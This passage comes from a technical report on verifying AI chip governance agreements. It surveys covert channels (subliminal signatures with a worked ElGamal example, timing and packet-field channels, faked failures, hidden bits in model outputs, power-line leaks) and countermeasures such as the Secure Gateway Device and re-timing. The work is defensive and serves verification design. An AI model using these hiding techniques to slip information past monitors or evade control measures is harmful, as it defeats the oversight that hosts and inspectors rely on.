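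A developer could cheat by feeding in the results of an earlier run as if they were fresh training data. Petrie and Aarne suggest that an auditor could inspect outside data and sign a fingerprint of it, or that the guarantee processor could accept only data that had existed for several months. If each run were capped at 10^26 operations, a three-month delay would stretch a run of 10^27 operations to about 30 months.

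The log shows how many chips worked together and how hard each one worked, so it should stay on the host's network, like the receipts described earlier. Petrie and Aarne say the owner could choose whether to show the signed certificate to anyone.

The way guarantee processors get each other's public keys, which they need before exchanging data, also affects what leaves the site. In one version of the design, they request permission and the keys from an outside governance system, which reveals to that system how the host has arranged its cluster. In another, they look up the keys in a table stored on the device, so the lookup reveals nothing to outsiders. Both versions allow encrypted communication, so the table is the better choice for a host that does not need outside approval.

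The host's risk is that a guarantee processor with a hidden function could read almost everything. If the processor also encrypts the accelerator's outgoing traffic, the host cannot check that the traffic contains only what it should, so controlling the links that leave the facility is essential. To reduce this risk, Petrie and Aarne rely mainly on a published design. They also suggest installing processors from three different manufacturers, running the same instructions on each and comparing the outputs. That would make it hard for one malicious processor to hide data in a report, if the other two produce exactly the same message and can block any that differs. But a malicious processor might also use its position to disrupt the chip.

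The enclosure mainly protects the inspector. A fine conductive mesh in its walls can detect a cut, and Petrie and colleagues propose that any tampering should erase the secret keys on both chips. This would also protect the host's data if someone stole the hardware. Petrie and Aarne think a determined state could probably defeat the best current enclosures. They also estimate that new accelerators with built-in guarantee processors would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to replace older chips in frontier AI development, counting from when the manufacturer starts work. Replacing the network card with one that contains a guarantee processor would probably be faster.

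### Richer claims need deeper access

| Arrangement | What it can read | What it can send | Claims it can support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counter with a one-way connection | One total per period | The signed total, or a yes or no | How much computing a chip did |
| Firmware on the accelerator | Potentially everything on the chip | Anything, by any route the chip has | Location, totals and most claims about workloads |
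| Trusted execution environment | The workload that runs inside it | Whatever the checking program writes | Which software processed which data inside it |
| Guarantee processor on the data path | All traffic in and out, and possibly memory | Signed answers, and perhaps all the accelerator's encrypted traffic | Totals for a whole model, training data, safety tests |

A unit with deeper access can receive far more data. The counter in the earlier example receives about 6.5 bits a day. A guarantee processor in a modern network card could receive up to 100 gigabytes a second, enough for a terabyte of weights to pass in ten seconds. On an H100, one monitoring the links between GPUs would receive up to 900 gigabytes a second, and one monitoring the memory about 3,000.

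This makes it hard to recommend a single unit for every claim. A location check needs frequent outside contact but no access to the workload, while a claim about training needs deep access but perhaps only one answer a month. A host could use two separate units, so that the one that communicates often has no workload secrets to leak. The host could then focus its inspection on the other unit, whose rare messages are much easier to watch. Combining both jobs in one guarantee processor would be cheaper, but it would give the unit with the most access a regular reason to communicate.

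### Isolation measures

Separate units help only if the agreed input is the only thing that passes between them and the accelerator. The designer therefore has to remove each shared part or make its behaviour independent of the workload.

**Power and clock.** The unit should have its own power supply, with enough filtering that changes in the accelerator's power draw do not reach it. It also needs its own oscillator, which sets the pace of its circuits, so that a location reply takes the same time whether the accelerator is busy or idle. Filtering the power does not stop heat from passing between nearby parts, so readings from a sensitive thermometer in the unit could still reveal when the accelerator was working.

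**Fixed time slots.** When two parts must share a link or a memory, each can have its own time slots, which stay reserved even when it has nothing to send. If a shared memory handles one request at a time and serves whichever part is waiting, the unit gets an answer after one step when the accelerator is idle and perhaps two when it is busy, so each request can reveal one bit about the accelerator's activity. If odd steps always belong to the unit and even steps to the accelerator, the delay no longer depends on the accelerator. This wastes capacity, which matters for a GPU's main memory but hardly at all for a link that carries one report a day.

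Han and Talbot suggest that GPUs should serve programs in fair turns, so that one cannot starve another. This would stop their slowdown attack, but the covert channel could survive because, without a fixed schedule, a program would still wait longer whenever its neighbour had requests.

A unit that needs only totals should have no electrical path to the accelerator's memory, because a software rule against reading it could change with the next update. A guarantee processor that checks training data does need such a path. Petrie and Aarne note that Nvidia's protected mode blocked other manufacturers' devices from reading GPU memory directly, and that Nvidia might have to change it to let a guarantee processor in. A host would want that same protection against a spying device.

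**Erasure between uses.** Cutting the power clears a unit's working memory, as at the start of the flexHEG count. But a hidden function could store stolen data in the permanent memory that holds the signing key and perhaps a running total. The designer should make this memory just large enough for its purpose, such as holding a 256-bit signing key and a 64-bit total, which leaves almost no room for anything else. Updatable firmware makes this difficult because its storage has to hold a whole program. A host would have to compare the contents of that storage with the published version after each use.

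## Removing hidden messages from signed reports

A governance unit that receives no secrets cannot leak any, but many reports require the unit to receive secret data. The host then has to examine what the unit sends. Reading the report is not enough, because its digital signature can carry a hidden message and still be valid. Cryptographers call this a subliminal channel.

### Reports the host can read

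The host must first be able to read the report. If the unit encrypts the report for the inspector, the host cannot tell whether it contains a location or a stolen key.

Gustavus Simmons, a mathematician at Sandia National Laboratories (a US nuclear weapons laboratory), met this problem in the early 1970s. His paper *A Natural Taxonomy for Digital Information Authentication Schemes* describes seismic stations that Sandia designed to check whether the Soviet Union was obeying a proposed ban on nuclear tests. The Soviets had to be able to read the data, because otherwise the stations could have sent the Americans anything. The Americans had to be sure that the Soviets could not forge it. The ordinary military practice was to attach a secret code to each message and encrypt the two together, so that an enemy could not move the code to a false message. This could not meet both demands, because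 it proved who had sent a message only by keeping the message secret.

Public-key cryptography, which became public a few years later, separates the ability to check messages from the ability to write them. The station would use a secret key that only the Americans knew, and both sides would hold the matching key for reading and checking messages. The Soviets could even hold back each transmission while they checked it, but they could not forge one. A later Sandia paper, *Authentication of data for monitoring a comprehensive test ban treaty*, recommends public-key methods for the international network of test-ban stations, and slides from Sandia National Laboratories (2014) describe signatures on the network's data.

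A governance unit can follow the same rule by signing a readable report and passing it to the host's computer, which checks it and forwards it to the inspector. If the host wants to keep third parties from reading the report in transit, its computer can encrypt the connection to the inspector. The unit should never have an encrypted connection of its own.

### A flaw in a missile count

Simmons found that readable, signed messages were still not safe. According to *The history of subliminal channels* (Simmons, 1998), the United States was considering a system in 1978 that would show the Soviet Union how many Minuteman missiles stood in a field of 1,000 silos without revealing which silos held them. The system's replies had to carry signatures that the Soviets could check and the Americans could not forge.

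Klaus Schmeh, who writes about the history of codes, gives a fuller account on ScienceBlogs (2018). Trucks would move 100 missiles and some dummy loads between the silos so that the Soviets could never target every missile. A sealed box in each silo would detect whether a missile was present and sign the result with a Soviet-built cryptographic module. Simmons realised that the module could hide extra information in its signatures. Ten bits can identify one of 1,000 silos. The US National Security Agency reportedly accepted that this could work in theory but thought it would be easy to prevent.

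The system cost too much, so the United States never used it. The details of the story are uncertain, since Schmeh relies on a chapter that Simmons wrote about 20 years later from old notes he no longer fully understood. One of Schmeh's readers doubts that Simmons named the right missile. But the flaw is real, because Simmons published working examples of it.

### How a signature carries a second message

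*The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures* (Simmons, 1985) describes the simplest example, in which the signer has two secret keys instead of one. Signatures made with either key pass the same public check. The signer uses the first key to send a 0 and the second to send a 1. The host sees a correct signature each time, but a receiver who knows both keys can tell which one the signer used.

Many real signature schemes offer far more than two choices, because the signer picks a fresh random number for every signature. Simmons used a scheme by the cryptographer Taher ElGamal. Everyone knows a prime number *p*, a number *g*, and the signer's public key *k* = *g^u* mod *p*, where "mod *p*" means the remainder after dividing by *p*. Only the signer knows *u*. To sign a message *m*, the signer:

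1. picks a random number *r* that has no common factor with *p* − 1;
2. computes *x* = *g^r* mod *p*;
3. finds the *y* for which *m* = *ux* + *ry* mod (*p* − 1).

The signature is the pair (*x*, *y*), and anyone can check that *g^m* = *k^x* · *x^y* mod *p*.

Nothing in that check tests whether *r* was random. The signer can use a secret message as *r*, and a receiver who knows *u* gets it back by solving the equation in step 3:

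*r* = (*m* − *ux*) / *y* mod (*p* − 1).

With the toy values *p* = 23, *g* = 5 and *u* = 3, the public key is 10. To sign the message 8 while secretly sending a 7, the signer sets *r* = 7 and gets the signature (17, 19). Both sides of the public check come to 16, so the signature is valid. A receiver who knows *u* can recover the 7.

The US government's Digital Signature Algorithm (DSA) descends from ElGamal's scheme. It permits a similar channel, according to Simmons's abstract for a later paper, which circulated on the Cypherpunks mailing list (1993). The hidden message can be as long as the random number, according to *DSA Security Enhancement through Efficient Nonce Generation* (2015). The signer encrypts the message first so that it looks random.

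A receiver who doesn't know the signing key can still get a few bits. The signer and receiver agree that the last ten bits of *x* are the message, and the signer tries random numbers until those bits match it. This takes about 1,000 tries on average, and every extra bit doubles the work, so 40 bits would take about a trillion tries. *Algorithm Substitution Attacks from a Steganographic Perspective* (Berndt and Liśkiewicz, 2017) proves that an attack that works on any scheme, without using the details of its design, can hide only a number of bits that grows with the logarithm of the scheme's security level.

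The table gives the most that one chip could leak if it sent one signed report a minute, which is 1,440 a day.

| | Receiver knows the signing key | Signer retries until ten bits fit |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden bits per report | Up to 256 | 10 |
| Hidden bits per day | Up to 368,640 | 14,400 |
| Time to leak a 256-bit key | One report | 26 minutes |

Even the smaller channel exceeds the cloud company's limit of 64 bits per key within seven reports. A reply deadline would not help much. Because *x* does not depend on the message, the unit can look for suitable random numbers while idle.

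The host should not assume that the receiver lacks the signing key. The chipmaker may have kept copies of the keys it installed. A malicious unit can also reveal its key in one signature by using a value of *r* that the receiver expects, because *u* is then the only unknown in the equation in step 3. In the toy example, anyone who knows that *r* was 7 can work out that *u* is 3.

*Results concerning the bandwidth of subliminal channels* (Simmons, 1998) links the size of the hidden channel to how much the signer trusts the receiver. Simmons had conjectured that a signer who does not fully trust the receiver can send only a few hidden bits, with the number growing logarithmically. Anyone who holds the signing key can forge reports, so a spy who shares it must trust the receiver. This is not a concern when a chipmaker receives messages from its own firmware.

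### Formats with no spare fields

Without any cryptography, the host can block the easiest ways to hide a message. In Simmons's seismic design, each message contained the data plus agreed identifiers, such as the station number, date, clock time and message number. The Americans used these identifiers to recognise a genuine message, and the Soviets could predict most of them.

Every field in a chip's report can have a fixed position and length. The report should have no padding that the unit can fill with arbitrary data and no optional field for the manufacturer. The host's computer can then reject any report that differs from the expected one.

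A report that gives the time to the microsecond can hide about 20 bits in the last six digits, because they can take a million values and the host cannot predict them. Rounding to the minute removes these digits. Alternatively, the host can supply the time, and the unit can refuse to sign if it does not match the unit's own clock. For data leaving an AI data centre, *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) lists precise timestamps, one-time random numbers, GPU temperatures and fan speeds as values that nobody can verify, and leaves it to the rules of an agreement to limit them.

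### Signatures with only one valid form

When the report format is fixed, the unit can choose only the signature. Some signature schemes remove that choice too, because only one signature passes the check for each message. One example is the textbook form of RSA, a public-key method. The signer hashes the message to a number *h* and uses the private key *d* to compute *s* = *h^d* mod *n*. Anyone can check that *s^e* = *h* mod *n* with the public values *e* and *n*. If the signer generated the keys properly, only one *s* passes.

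Berndt and Liśkiewicz show that such unique signatures resist tampering as long as every signature the unit produces must be valid. The host can enforce this by checking each signature before forwarding it. The unit can then only send the right signature or fail to send one.

The host also has to check the public key. A badly made RSA key lets several signatures pass for the same message, and a unit can hide bits in a key by generating keys until one contains them. Both risks are easier to manage if the unit makes its key before it has any access to the host's workload, when it has no secrets to leak. Unique signatures are probably the simplest remedy for a short daily report, but they are less suitable for chips that will stay in use for many years. A large quantum computer could break RSA, and ML-DSA, the main signature scheme that the US standards agency NIST adopted in 2024 to resist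 such computers, accepts many signatures for the same message.

Deterministic signatures sound similar but give the host much less assurance. In Ed25519, a widely used scheme, the signer computes the random number from the message and a secret instead of drawing it fresh. An honest signer therefore produces the same signature every time it signs the same message. But signatures made with other numbers also pass the public check, and only someone who holds the secret can recompute the number and see whether the unit followed the rule.

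Berndt and Liśkiewicz prove that nobody can secretly replace a deterministic algorithm with a leaking one. In their formal test for encryption, however, the tester chooses the key and can compute the correct output. A host cannot do this because it does not have the unit's key. It could ask the unit to sign the same message twice and compare the results, but a malicious unit could pass by choosing one leaking signature for each message and returning it every time.

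### Random numbers that both sides make

If the scheme needs a random number, the host can help generate it. One side picks a number and sends a commitment to it, the other side then sends its own number, and they combine the two. Neither side can control the result, because the first can't change its number after committing to it, and the second chooses without knowing the first's number.

*Subliminal-Free Authentication and Signature* (Desmedt, 1988) applied this to signatures. The signer commits to a number, the host replies with a random one, and the signer has to use the product of the two numbers. The signer then reveals its number so the host can check.

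In ElGamal's scheme the unit cannot reveal *r*, because the host could then work out the signing key and forge reports. There is a way round this. The unit picks a number *a* and sends the host only *g^a* mod *p*. The host picks a random number *b*, again with no factor in common with *p* − 1, and the unit signs with *r* = *ab*. The host checks that

*x* = (*g^a*)*^b* mod *p*,

which it can do without knowing *a*. In the toy example, if *a* is 7 the unit sends 17. If the host then picks 3, the signature must begin with 17³ mod 23, which is 14. The unit had to commit to *a* before it saw the 3, so it could not steer *x* towards a hidden message. Once *x* is fixed, only one *y* passes the check.

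This assumes that the host's random numbers are unpredictable and that the unit supports the extra step, which an existing chip may not. To protect the inspector, the unit also needs a fresh *a* every time, even after the host has cut its power. If it ever reused *a* with a different *b*, the host would have two equations with two unknowns and could solve them for the signing key.

Cankaya and colleagues propose joint coin tosses for a gateway that watches all traffic in and out of an AI data centre. They worry mainly that the host will smuggle out the results of undeclared work, for example in connection numbers that network equipment normally picks at random. The host and inspector would generate random numbers together before the traffic arrives. An auditor could check numbers set by a fixed rule afterwards, but Cankaya and colleagues rejected this option because predictable numbers would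 let attackers hijack connections. They suggest generating encryption keys jointly too, because a host that picks its own keys could hide messages in them. They have not yet built the gateway.

### A device that blends in its own randomness

Desmedt also described an "active warden", a device that the host could run between the unit and the inspector. Cryptographers now call a similar idea a reverse firewall. It removes any information that a compromised machine has hidden in its outgoing messages, rather than keeping attacks out as an ordinary firewall does.

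Desmedt's version replaces the signature with a short conversation. The unit proves that a message is genuine by answering the inspector's random questions, and everything passes through the host's device:

1. The unit sends a number that is supposed to be random.
2. The device multiplies it by a truly random number of its own and passes on the product.
3. The inspector sends a random question, and the unit answers it.
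4. The device checks the answer, adjusts it to match its own random number, and forwards it.

The inspector's final check still works, but the numbers the inspector sees are now random, no matter how the unit chose its own numbers. The device cannot forge a report because it does not hold the unit's secret. If the device fails or the host misuses it, only the host loses any protection.

The inspector's questions can also carry hidden messages to the unit, since a supposedly random question could be an instruction. In Desmedt's remedy, the device commits to random bits of its own and then mixes them into the question. The commitment assures the inspector that the device did not pick a convenient question. The random challenge in a location check needs the same treatment, because it could trigger a hidden function.

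The conversation convinces only the inspector who took part in it, so it would not help a regulator who needs to show a court a signed location report. Desmedt's version for signatures needs the unit's cooperation, and he describes it as less practical. The host's device also cannot re-randomise an ElGamal signature on its own, because that requires the signing key.

None of these methods stops a unit from failing on purpose. Desmedt counts this as one bit and argues that it isn't a subliminal channel, because the warden notices it and can punish the sender. For a unit that reports every minute, one bit is too low. If the unit fails once a day at a minute of its choice, or not at all, there are 1,441 possible outcomes, or about 10.5 bits. Twenty-five such units could leak a 256-bit key in a day. The host can remove any unit that sends an invalid message, though some units will fail by accident.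 Simmons asked in 1998 whether a truly "subliminal-free" channel is a contradiction in terms.

### Releasing the key later

In 1972, before public-key cryptography was available, Simmons and two colleagues found a compromise for the seismic stations. The station sent its data in readable form and added a short authenticator, which it computed from the whole message with a secret key. The Soviets could read the data at once, and could check the authenticator by recomputing it after the Americans later handed over the key. To hide a chosen message in the authenticator, the Americans would have had to find a key that produced exactly that authenticator from that data, which is as hard as breaking the cipher.

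Until the host gets the key, it has to trust the unit, so Simmons suggested using a new key for every short block of data. This would cut the wait to little more than the round-trip time of a satellite link. The inspector must receive each block before releasing its key, because the host can forge reports once it has the key.

Delayed release would also let the host check deterministic signatures. If the unit used a new signing key each day and the inspector published the old key the next morning, the host could recompute every signature from the day before and find any that did not match. The unit would have to commit to its keys in advance. Otherwise it could try one key after another until a signature contained the bits of a hidden message.

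But the host only finds out about a leak after it has happened. With a new key each hour and one report a minute, a unit could send 60 false authenticators before anyone could check them. Each is 128 bits, so two would be enough to leak an encryption key. The host could then remove the unit and accuse the inspector with good evidence. That may deter a government that values the agreement, but it would not undo a leak of model weights.

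A released key also makes old reports useless as proof to outsiders, since by then both sides could have written them. Simmons saw the same problem whenever the inspector holds the signing key. If the Americans announced a violation, the Soviets could say that the Americans had forged the data. His answer was to chain separate signing devices from the host, the inspector and a neutral arbiter. Each party would keep its own signing key secret and share the matching key for checking signatures. In *How to insure that data acquired to verify treaty compliance are trustworthy* (1988), he wrote that the parties could then forge a report only if they all worked together, and he called this a complete technical solution. However, the scheme deals only with changes to the data, and every device in the chain adds another signature that the host must check for hidden messages.

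## Controlling the timing and the wire

Even when a report has an agreed format and only one valid signature, the unit can leak a secret through the report's timing, its place in a sequence of reports, whether it is sent at all, or the shape of the signal on the wire.

If the 4,000 units in the earlier example each send one report a day, the order of the reports alone could encode about 42,000 bits, or more than 160 encryption keys. The units would need a shared code and a shared secret, but chips with identical firmware and a common key could easily have both. The host's computer can easily remove this channel by collecting the reports and sorting them by serial number before forwarding them. The other choices take more work to remove.

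### One-way links and the pump

An optical fibre with a transmitter at one end and only a receiver at the other carries data in one direction, regardless of the software at either end. If a governance unit sends its reports over such a link, nobody can use the link to send it a command, trigger a hidden function or install new firmware. The link does not limit what the unit sends out. It also cannot support a location check, because the unit has to receive a challenge before it can reply.

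One-way links are unreliable because the receiver cannot confirm that a message arrived. Kang and Moskowitz (1993), in *A Pump for Rapid, Reliable, Secure Communication*, studied this problem at the US Naval Research Laboratory for a classified system that received data from a less secret one. If the classified system sent no acknowledgements, the sender could not tell when to resend a message or delete its own copy. But if it sent them, spyware inside it could leak secrets by varying the delay before each one.

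Kang, Moskowitz and colleagues (1996), in *A Case Study of Two NRL Pump Prototypes*, give the example of spyware that can make each acknowledgement take either 1 or 2 milliseconds. Let *N*(*k*) be the number of different sequences of acknowledgements that take *k* milliseconds in total. Since the last one takes either 1 or 2 milliseconds,

*N*(*k*) = *N*(*k* − 1) + *N*(*k* − 2).

The number of possible signals follows the Fibonacci sequence, which grows by a factor of about 1.618 at each step. The channel therefore carries log₂ 1.618, or about 0.69 bits, per millisecond. At that rate, a 256-bit key would leak in less than 0.4 seconds.

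Kang and Moskowitz's solution, the Pump, is a buffer between the two systems. It stores each incoming message, sends the acknowledgement itself, and passes the message on when the classified system is ready. It waits a random time before each acknowledgement, and the average wait follows the classified system's recent speed. Spyware can still influence that average, but only slowly and with a lot of noise. The random wait has no fixed maximum. If it never exceeded 10 milliseconds, spyware could send a clear signal by waiting 11.

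Kang and Moskowitz put the worst-case leak at 1/(*nT*) with the Pump and 1/*T* without it, where *T* is the shortest possible acknowledgement time and *n* is the number of messages the buffer holds. With *T* at 1 millisecond and a buffer of 100 messages, the limit falls from 1,000 bits per second to 10. Their proof is incomplete for spyware that signals only by changing its average speed, though they argue that the limit should hold in that case.

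Kang, Moskowitz and Chincheck describe in *The Pump* how the laboratory later built the device. The device is a poor fit for chip governance because even at 10 bits per second, a 256-bit key would leak in 26 seconds. The Pump's program must also be trustworthy, which is easier to arrange when one navy owns both systems than when a host and an inspector distrust each other.

Kang and colleagues mention that sending acknowledgements at fixed intervals would be a complete fix, but object that the interval would have to allow for the slowest case, which would hold up all traffic. A host that sends one short report a day can easily accept that delay. It could also do without acknowledgements and send several copies of each report at agreed times.

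### Releasing messages on a fixed schedule

Re-timing means holding messages and releasing them on a fixed schedule. In the simplest version, the unit sends its report to the host's computer during the morning, and the computer forwards it at exactly noon by its own clock, so the inspector cannot tell when the unit finished.

The alternative is to watch for suspicious timing and interfere only when it appears. In *NetWarden*, Xing, Kang and Chen (2020) built a device that does this for packets, the small blocks of data that servers send over a network. In tests, a compromised server hid bits by lengthening or shortening the gaps between packets. When it changed the gaps by more than 400 microseconds, a nearby receiver read almost every bit. With the device running, the receiver got about half the bits right, no better than guessing.

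That is a good result, but the device uses statistics to decide which connections to disturb, and Xing and colleagues acknowledge that no such detector is perfect. In *Methods of IPD normalization to counteract IP timing covert channels*, Kogos and Sokolov recommend evening out the gaps between packets from the start, which removes the need for detection. This suits a governance unit because its traffic is too light for the delay to matter.

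A unit that sends on schedule could still leak data if its own light reaches the inspector. Fibre links often use only the light's brightness, so the unit could hide data in the polarisation or phase, which an ordinary receiver ignores. The host's device therefore has to read the bits and resend them with its own transmitter.

Re-timing also works for location checks, even though the inspector measures delay. If a chip takes 2 to 3 milliseconds to sign a reply, depending on how busy it is, the host's device can release every reply exactly 4 milliseconds after the challenge arrived. This hides how busy the chip was, but adds at most 2 milliseconds, which increases the radius of the inspector's circle by up to 300 km. The inspector does not have to trust the device, because a delay cannot make a chip look nearer.

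A schedule cannot hide a missing report, so a unit that reports every minute can leak about 10.5 bits a day by choosing which minute to miss. The host can cut this to one bit a day by holding the reports until midnight, then releasing all of them together, or none if any is missing.

With 4,000 units, that still allows up to 4,000 bits a day, since each unit's reports can be present or absent. Applying the all-or-nothing rule to the whole fleet would reduce the total to one bit, but then a single broken unit would block every report, and a cheating host could break one on purpose. The two sides would probably have to compromise, for example by releasing reports in groups of 100 chips, which would allow 40 bits a day. At that rate, a 256-bit key would take about a week to leak.

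### Overwriting free fields in packets

Every packet starts with a header, which holds the addresses and other details the network needs. Some header fields can take almost any value, so a sender can hide data in them. Xing and colleagues measured 16 bits per packet in an identification number and 32 bits per connection in the number from which the sender starts counting its data.

Their device overwrites such fields. It can replace the identification number with a random value. When it replaces the starting number, it has to remember the difference between the old and new values and adjust every later packet, or the connection would break. The device ran at almost 100 gigabits per second per port and added at most about 100 nanoseconds of delay.

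The device could not fully clean one field, which tells the other side how much data the receiver is ready to accept. The connection needs a roughly correct value in that field, so a sender could still hide 2 bits in each packet, enough to leak a 256-bit key in 128 packets. *Eliminating steganography in internet traffic with active wardens* had earlier named this limit "Minimal Requisite Fidelity". Los Alamos National Laboratory describes it as a level of precision that is acceptable to users but destroys hidden messages.

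The host can avoid this problem for a governance report by having its computer take the report out of the unit's packet, check it, and put it into a new packet with a header the computer writes. Free fields matter more in the data centre's ordinary traffic, which the host cannot reduce to one short message and which an inspector may want to monitor.

### The Secure Gateway Device

The most complete design for monitoring that traffic is the Secure Gateway Device by Cankaya and colleagues, mentioned earlier for its joint coin tosses. It is meant to help a host show that it has declared all the work done in its data centre.

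The inspector receives only hashes of the traffic. These hashes serve as commitments like those described earlier, and the inspector can later demand the data behind any of them. The host sends that data to a separate secure facility, which re-runs the work and checks the hash without showing the data to the inspector.

The gateway sits between the point where the host decrypts incoming traffic and the network that leads to its servers. It works as follows:

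1. The host and inspector generate random numbers together in advance.
2. The gateway replaces every free header field with one of these numbers or with a fixed value, such as zeros for padding. It keeps a table of the original values so that replies still reach the right connection.
3. It holds the packets and releases them on a fixed schedule.
4. The inspector's processor hashes the contents of each group of packets.
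5. The hashes travel to the inspector on a separate fibre that carries nothing else.
6. A passive tap on that fibre gives the host a copy of everything the processor sends.
7. A device that the host controls re-times the hashes.
8. A second passive tap, after the host's device, lets the inspector's processor check that the hashes are unchanged.

A passive tap is an optical splitter, a piece of glass that divides the light in a fibre between two outputs. It contains no processor or firmware where someone could hide a function. Optical isolators, which let light through in only one direction, prevent the host from using its copy to interfere with the inspector's.

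Neither side has to trust the other's processor, but each needs both its tap and the rest of the arrangement. With only a tap, the host could confirm that the hashes were correct but might miss a message hidden in their timing or in the polarisation of the light. Re-timing removes any such message, but the host's device could then swap a true hash for a false one, so the inspector checks the device's output.

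This is the design's main improvement over the network taps in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, which would record random samples of the data entering and leaving each accelerator. Both sides would first have to be satisfied that those taps had no hidden functions.

The host fears that the gateway could leak secrets to the inspector through the hashes, while the inspector fears that the host could use the gateway to sneak the results of undeclared work out of the building.

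### Secrets reaching the inspector

The inspector's processor reads all the traffic, including customers' questions and the model's answers, so the host has to control everything that comes out of it. The host can predict every bit the processor should send by computing the hashes from its own copy of the traffic. It should compare each hash with its own before its re-timing device releases it, because a single false hash could carry a whole 256-bit key. The host should never let the processor leave the building intact, since a hidden memory could hold months of traffic.

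Even correct hashes can reveal short texts, because the inspector can guess the text and check each guess against the hash, as with the unsalted hashes described earlier. Language models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and many services send each token to the user as soon as it is ready. If each hash covers one token and the rest of the packet is predictable, the inspector has only about 200,000 possibilities to try.

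Cankaya and colleagues assume a specialised chip that computes 200 trillion hashes a second, or about 5 × 10^20 in a month. If about 1,000 tokens could plausibly follow each token, the chip could guess any text of up to about seven tokens in that time. Because longer texts take more guesses, they recommend sending at least ten tokens at once, or computing each hash over many packets.

The number of hashes can also reveal how busy the data centre is. If each hash covers 100 packets, twice as much traffic produces twice as many hashes. This would be a problem for a state that wants to hide when its chips are working, though not for a cloud company that only wants to protect its customers' models. The state would need one hash for each fixed period, such as every second, whether or not there is traffic.

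Cankaya and colleagues give no estimate of how much could leak to the inspector. All their figures concern the opposite direction.

### Undeclared results leaving the building

In this direction, the concern is that the host might secretly train a model or run a forbidden experiment, then send the results to an accomplice by hiding them in ordinary traffic. Cankaya and colleagues give three estimates of how much data the host could hide, the last two for a cluster of 200,000 GPUs.

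**Packet counts and order.** Suppose the gateway releases packets every 10 milliseconds on a link of 100 gigabits per second. If each packet is 200 bytes, a window can hold up to 625,000 packets. The host can encode log₂ 625,000, or about 19, bits per window by choosing how many to send.

The order of packets from different connections could carry far more information. Ten packets, one from each of ten connections, can be sent in 3.6 million different orders, enough to encode about 22 bits. The proposed fix is to send a fixed number of packets for each connection in each window, in an agreed order. The host could then signal only by opening and closing connections.

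**Faked failures.** A hardware failure cuts a response off partway through, and the host can fake one. Cankaya and colleagues use Meta's figures from training its Llama 3 models, which imply about one failure per 50,000 GPU-hours, or 96 a day for the whole cluster. If each response has up to 8,000 tokens, the choice of where to cut it off carries about 13 bits, so the total is about 1,000 bits a day.

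The true figure may be higher, because an accomplice with many open connections could also learn something from which connections failed. The inspector can look for an unusual number of failures. The gateway could also interrupt some responses at random, so an accomplice could not tell which failures carried a message.

**Model outputs.** When a chip adds the same numbers in a different order, rounding changes the last digits, which occasionally changes the token a model picks. The facility that re-runs the work therefore has to tolerate some mismatches, and a cheating host can hide a message in them. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that the host could hide about 0.1 bits per token, based on tests of one model by Rinberg and colleagues. At 2,000 tokens per GPU per second, the cluster could send out about 40 million hidden bits a second.

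This is a worst case, because it assumes that every GPU is serving customers at full speed and that the host controls all the outputs. Still, it is by far the largest of the three. The best remedy is to remove the mismatches. In many cases, identical hardware can already reproduce the outputs bit for bit if the host records exactly which requests it processed together, with which software and random seeds. The facility could then treat any mismatch as suspicious.

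| Path | Direction | Estimate | Time to send a 256-bit key | Time to send 1 TB of weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Packet counts, before the order is fixed | Host to an accomplice outside | 19 bits per 10 ms | 0.14 seconds | about 130 years |
| Faked failures | Host to an accomplice outside | 1,000 bits a day | 6 hours | about 20 million years |
| Model outputs, worst case | Host to an accomplice outside | 40 million bits a second | under 0.01 ms | under 3 days |
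| Hashes | Host's secrets to the inspector | None given | | |

The host also has a reason to want these paths closed, because a hidden function in the accelerators could use them to steal from the host. For example, malicious firmware could steer a model's outputs so that a customer who knew the code could read the model's weights from the answers. Closing the outgoing paths would not stop the customer from sending instructions to the hidden function, because the gateway does not limit what people can hide in incoming requests.

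### Paths that bypass the gateway

The design assumes that information can leave the building only through the gateway. Cankaya and colleagues rely on physical monitoring to ensure this, and they name three paths it might miss: radio signals, signals on the power line, and heat.

Leaks through the power line are difficult to prevent. An H100 can draw about 700 watts, so 100,000 of them can draw about 70 megawatts. A hidden function that slowed the chips slightly in a pattern could change the building's power draw by several megawatts, and anyone with a meter on the supply line could read the pattern. At one bit every ten seconds, a 256-bit key would leak in about 43 minutes. On-site batteries could smooth out the changes, and metal shielding can block radio signals, but the host would have to test both.

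An inspector has a harder job, because a cheating host owns the building and could install a transmitter in it. Cankaya and colleagues compare this to an insider threat, since the host would be communicating secretly with its own hardware. They consider it "likely futile" to try to stop every bit from getting out. They worry about a host that does a lot of hidden computing and needs to send out only a short result, such as which of two designs worked better.

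The gateway cannot detect the hidden computing, so its proposers want other checks alongside it, such as taps on the links between servers. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) examines another option, a power meter that the inspector trusts. A meter cannot confirm that the declared work ran, so the paper's analysis has to assume it did. Re-running the work behind the gateway's hashes could confirm this.

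Nobody has built the gateway yet. Cankaya and colleagues' Python simulation handled about 39 million bits a second, roughly 2,500 times slower than a single 100-gigabit link. The gateway's parts are more mature. Stock exchanges already use similar taps to record every trade, and Xing and colleagues' device overwrote header fields at full speed. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration to cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months.

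The host would also have to store all the traffic behind the hashes for as long as the inspector may ask for it. The estimate for 100,000 GPUs is up to 1,260 million gigabytes a year, though more efficient formats could reduce this a lot. Disks for that much data would cost about €22.5 million, less than 1% of the cost of the data centre. But the archive would contain a year of customers' conversations with the model, which the host would also have to keep secret.

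## Checking the design and firmware for hidden functions

Limits on format and timing reduce what a hidden function can send, but a few bits still get through. A host therefore also wants evidence that its governance units contain no hidden function, and such evidence is hard to produce. Harack, Trager and colleagues point out in *Verification for International AI Governance* that a state can prove it has an AI capability by demonstrating it, but may need a great deal of evidence to prove that it lacks one.

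### Tests miss rare triggers

Chipmakers test their designs heavily, mostly by simulating them before manufacture. These tests mainly show whether a chip does what its designers intended, and rarely whether it does anything else, according to *Research Needs for Secure, Trustworthy, and Reliable Semiconductors*, CCC and SRC's report of a 2013 workshop for chip engineers and software researchers. Engineers test a chip against a specification, which lists what the chip should do and usually leaves out what it should not do.

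A location unit that signs every challenge it receives could contain an added circuit that compares each challenge with a secret 128-bit number. If they match, the unit replies with a stolen key instead of a signature. The comparison needs only about 255 simple logic gates. The person who planted the circuit can trigger it with one message, but a host trying to find the trigger by testing might have to try all 2^128 challenges, or about 3.4 × 10^38. At a billion tests a second, that would take about 10^22 years.

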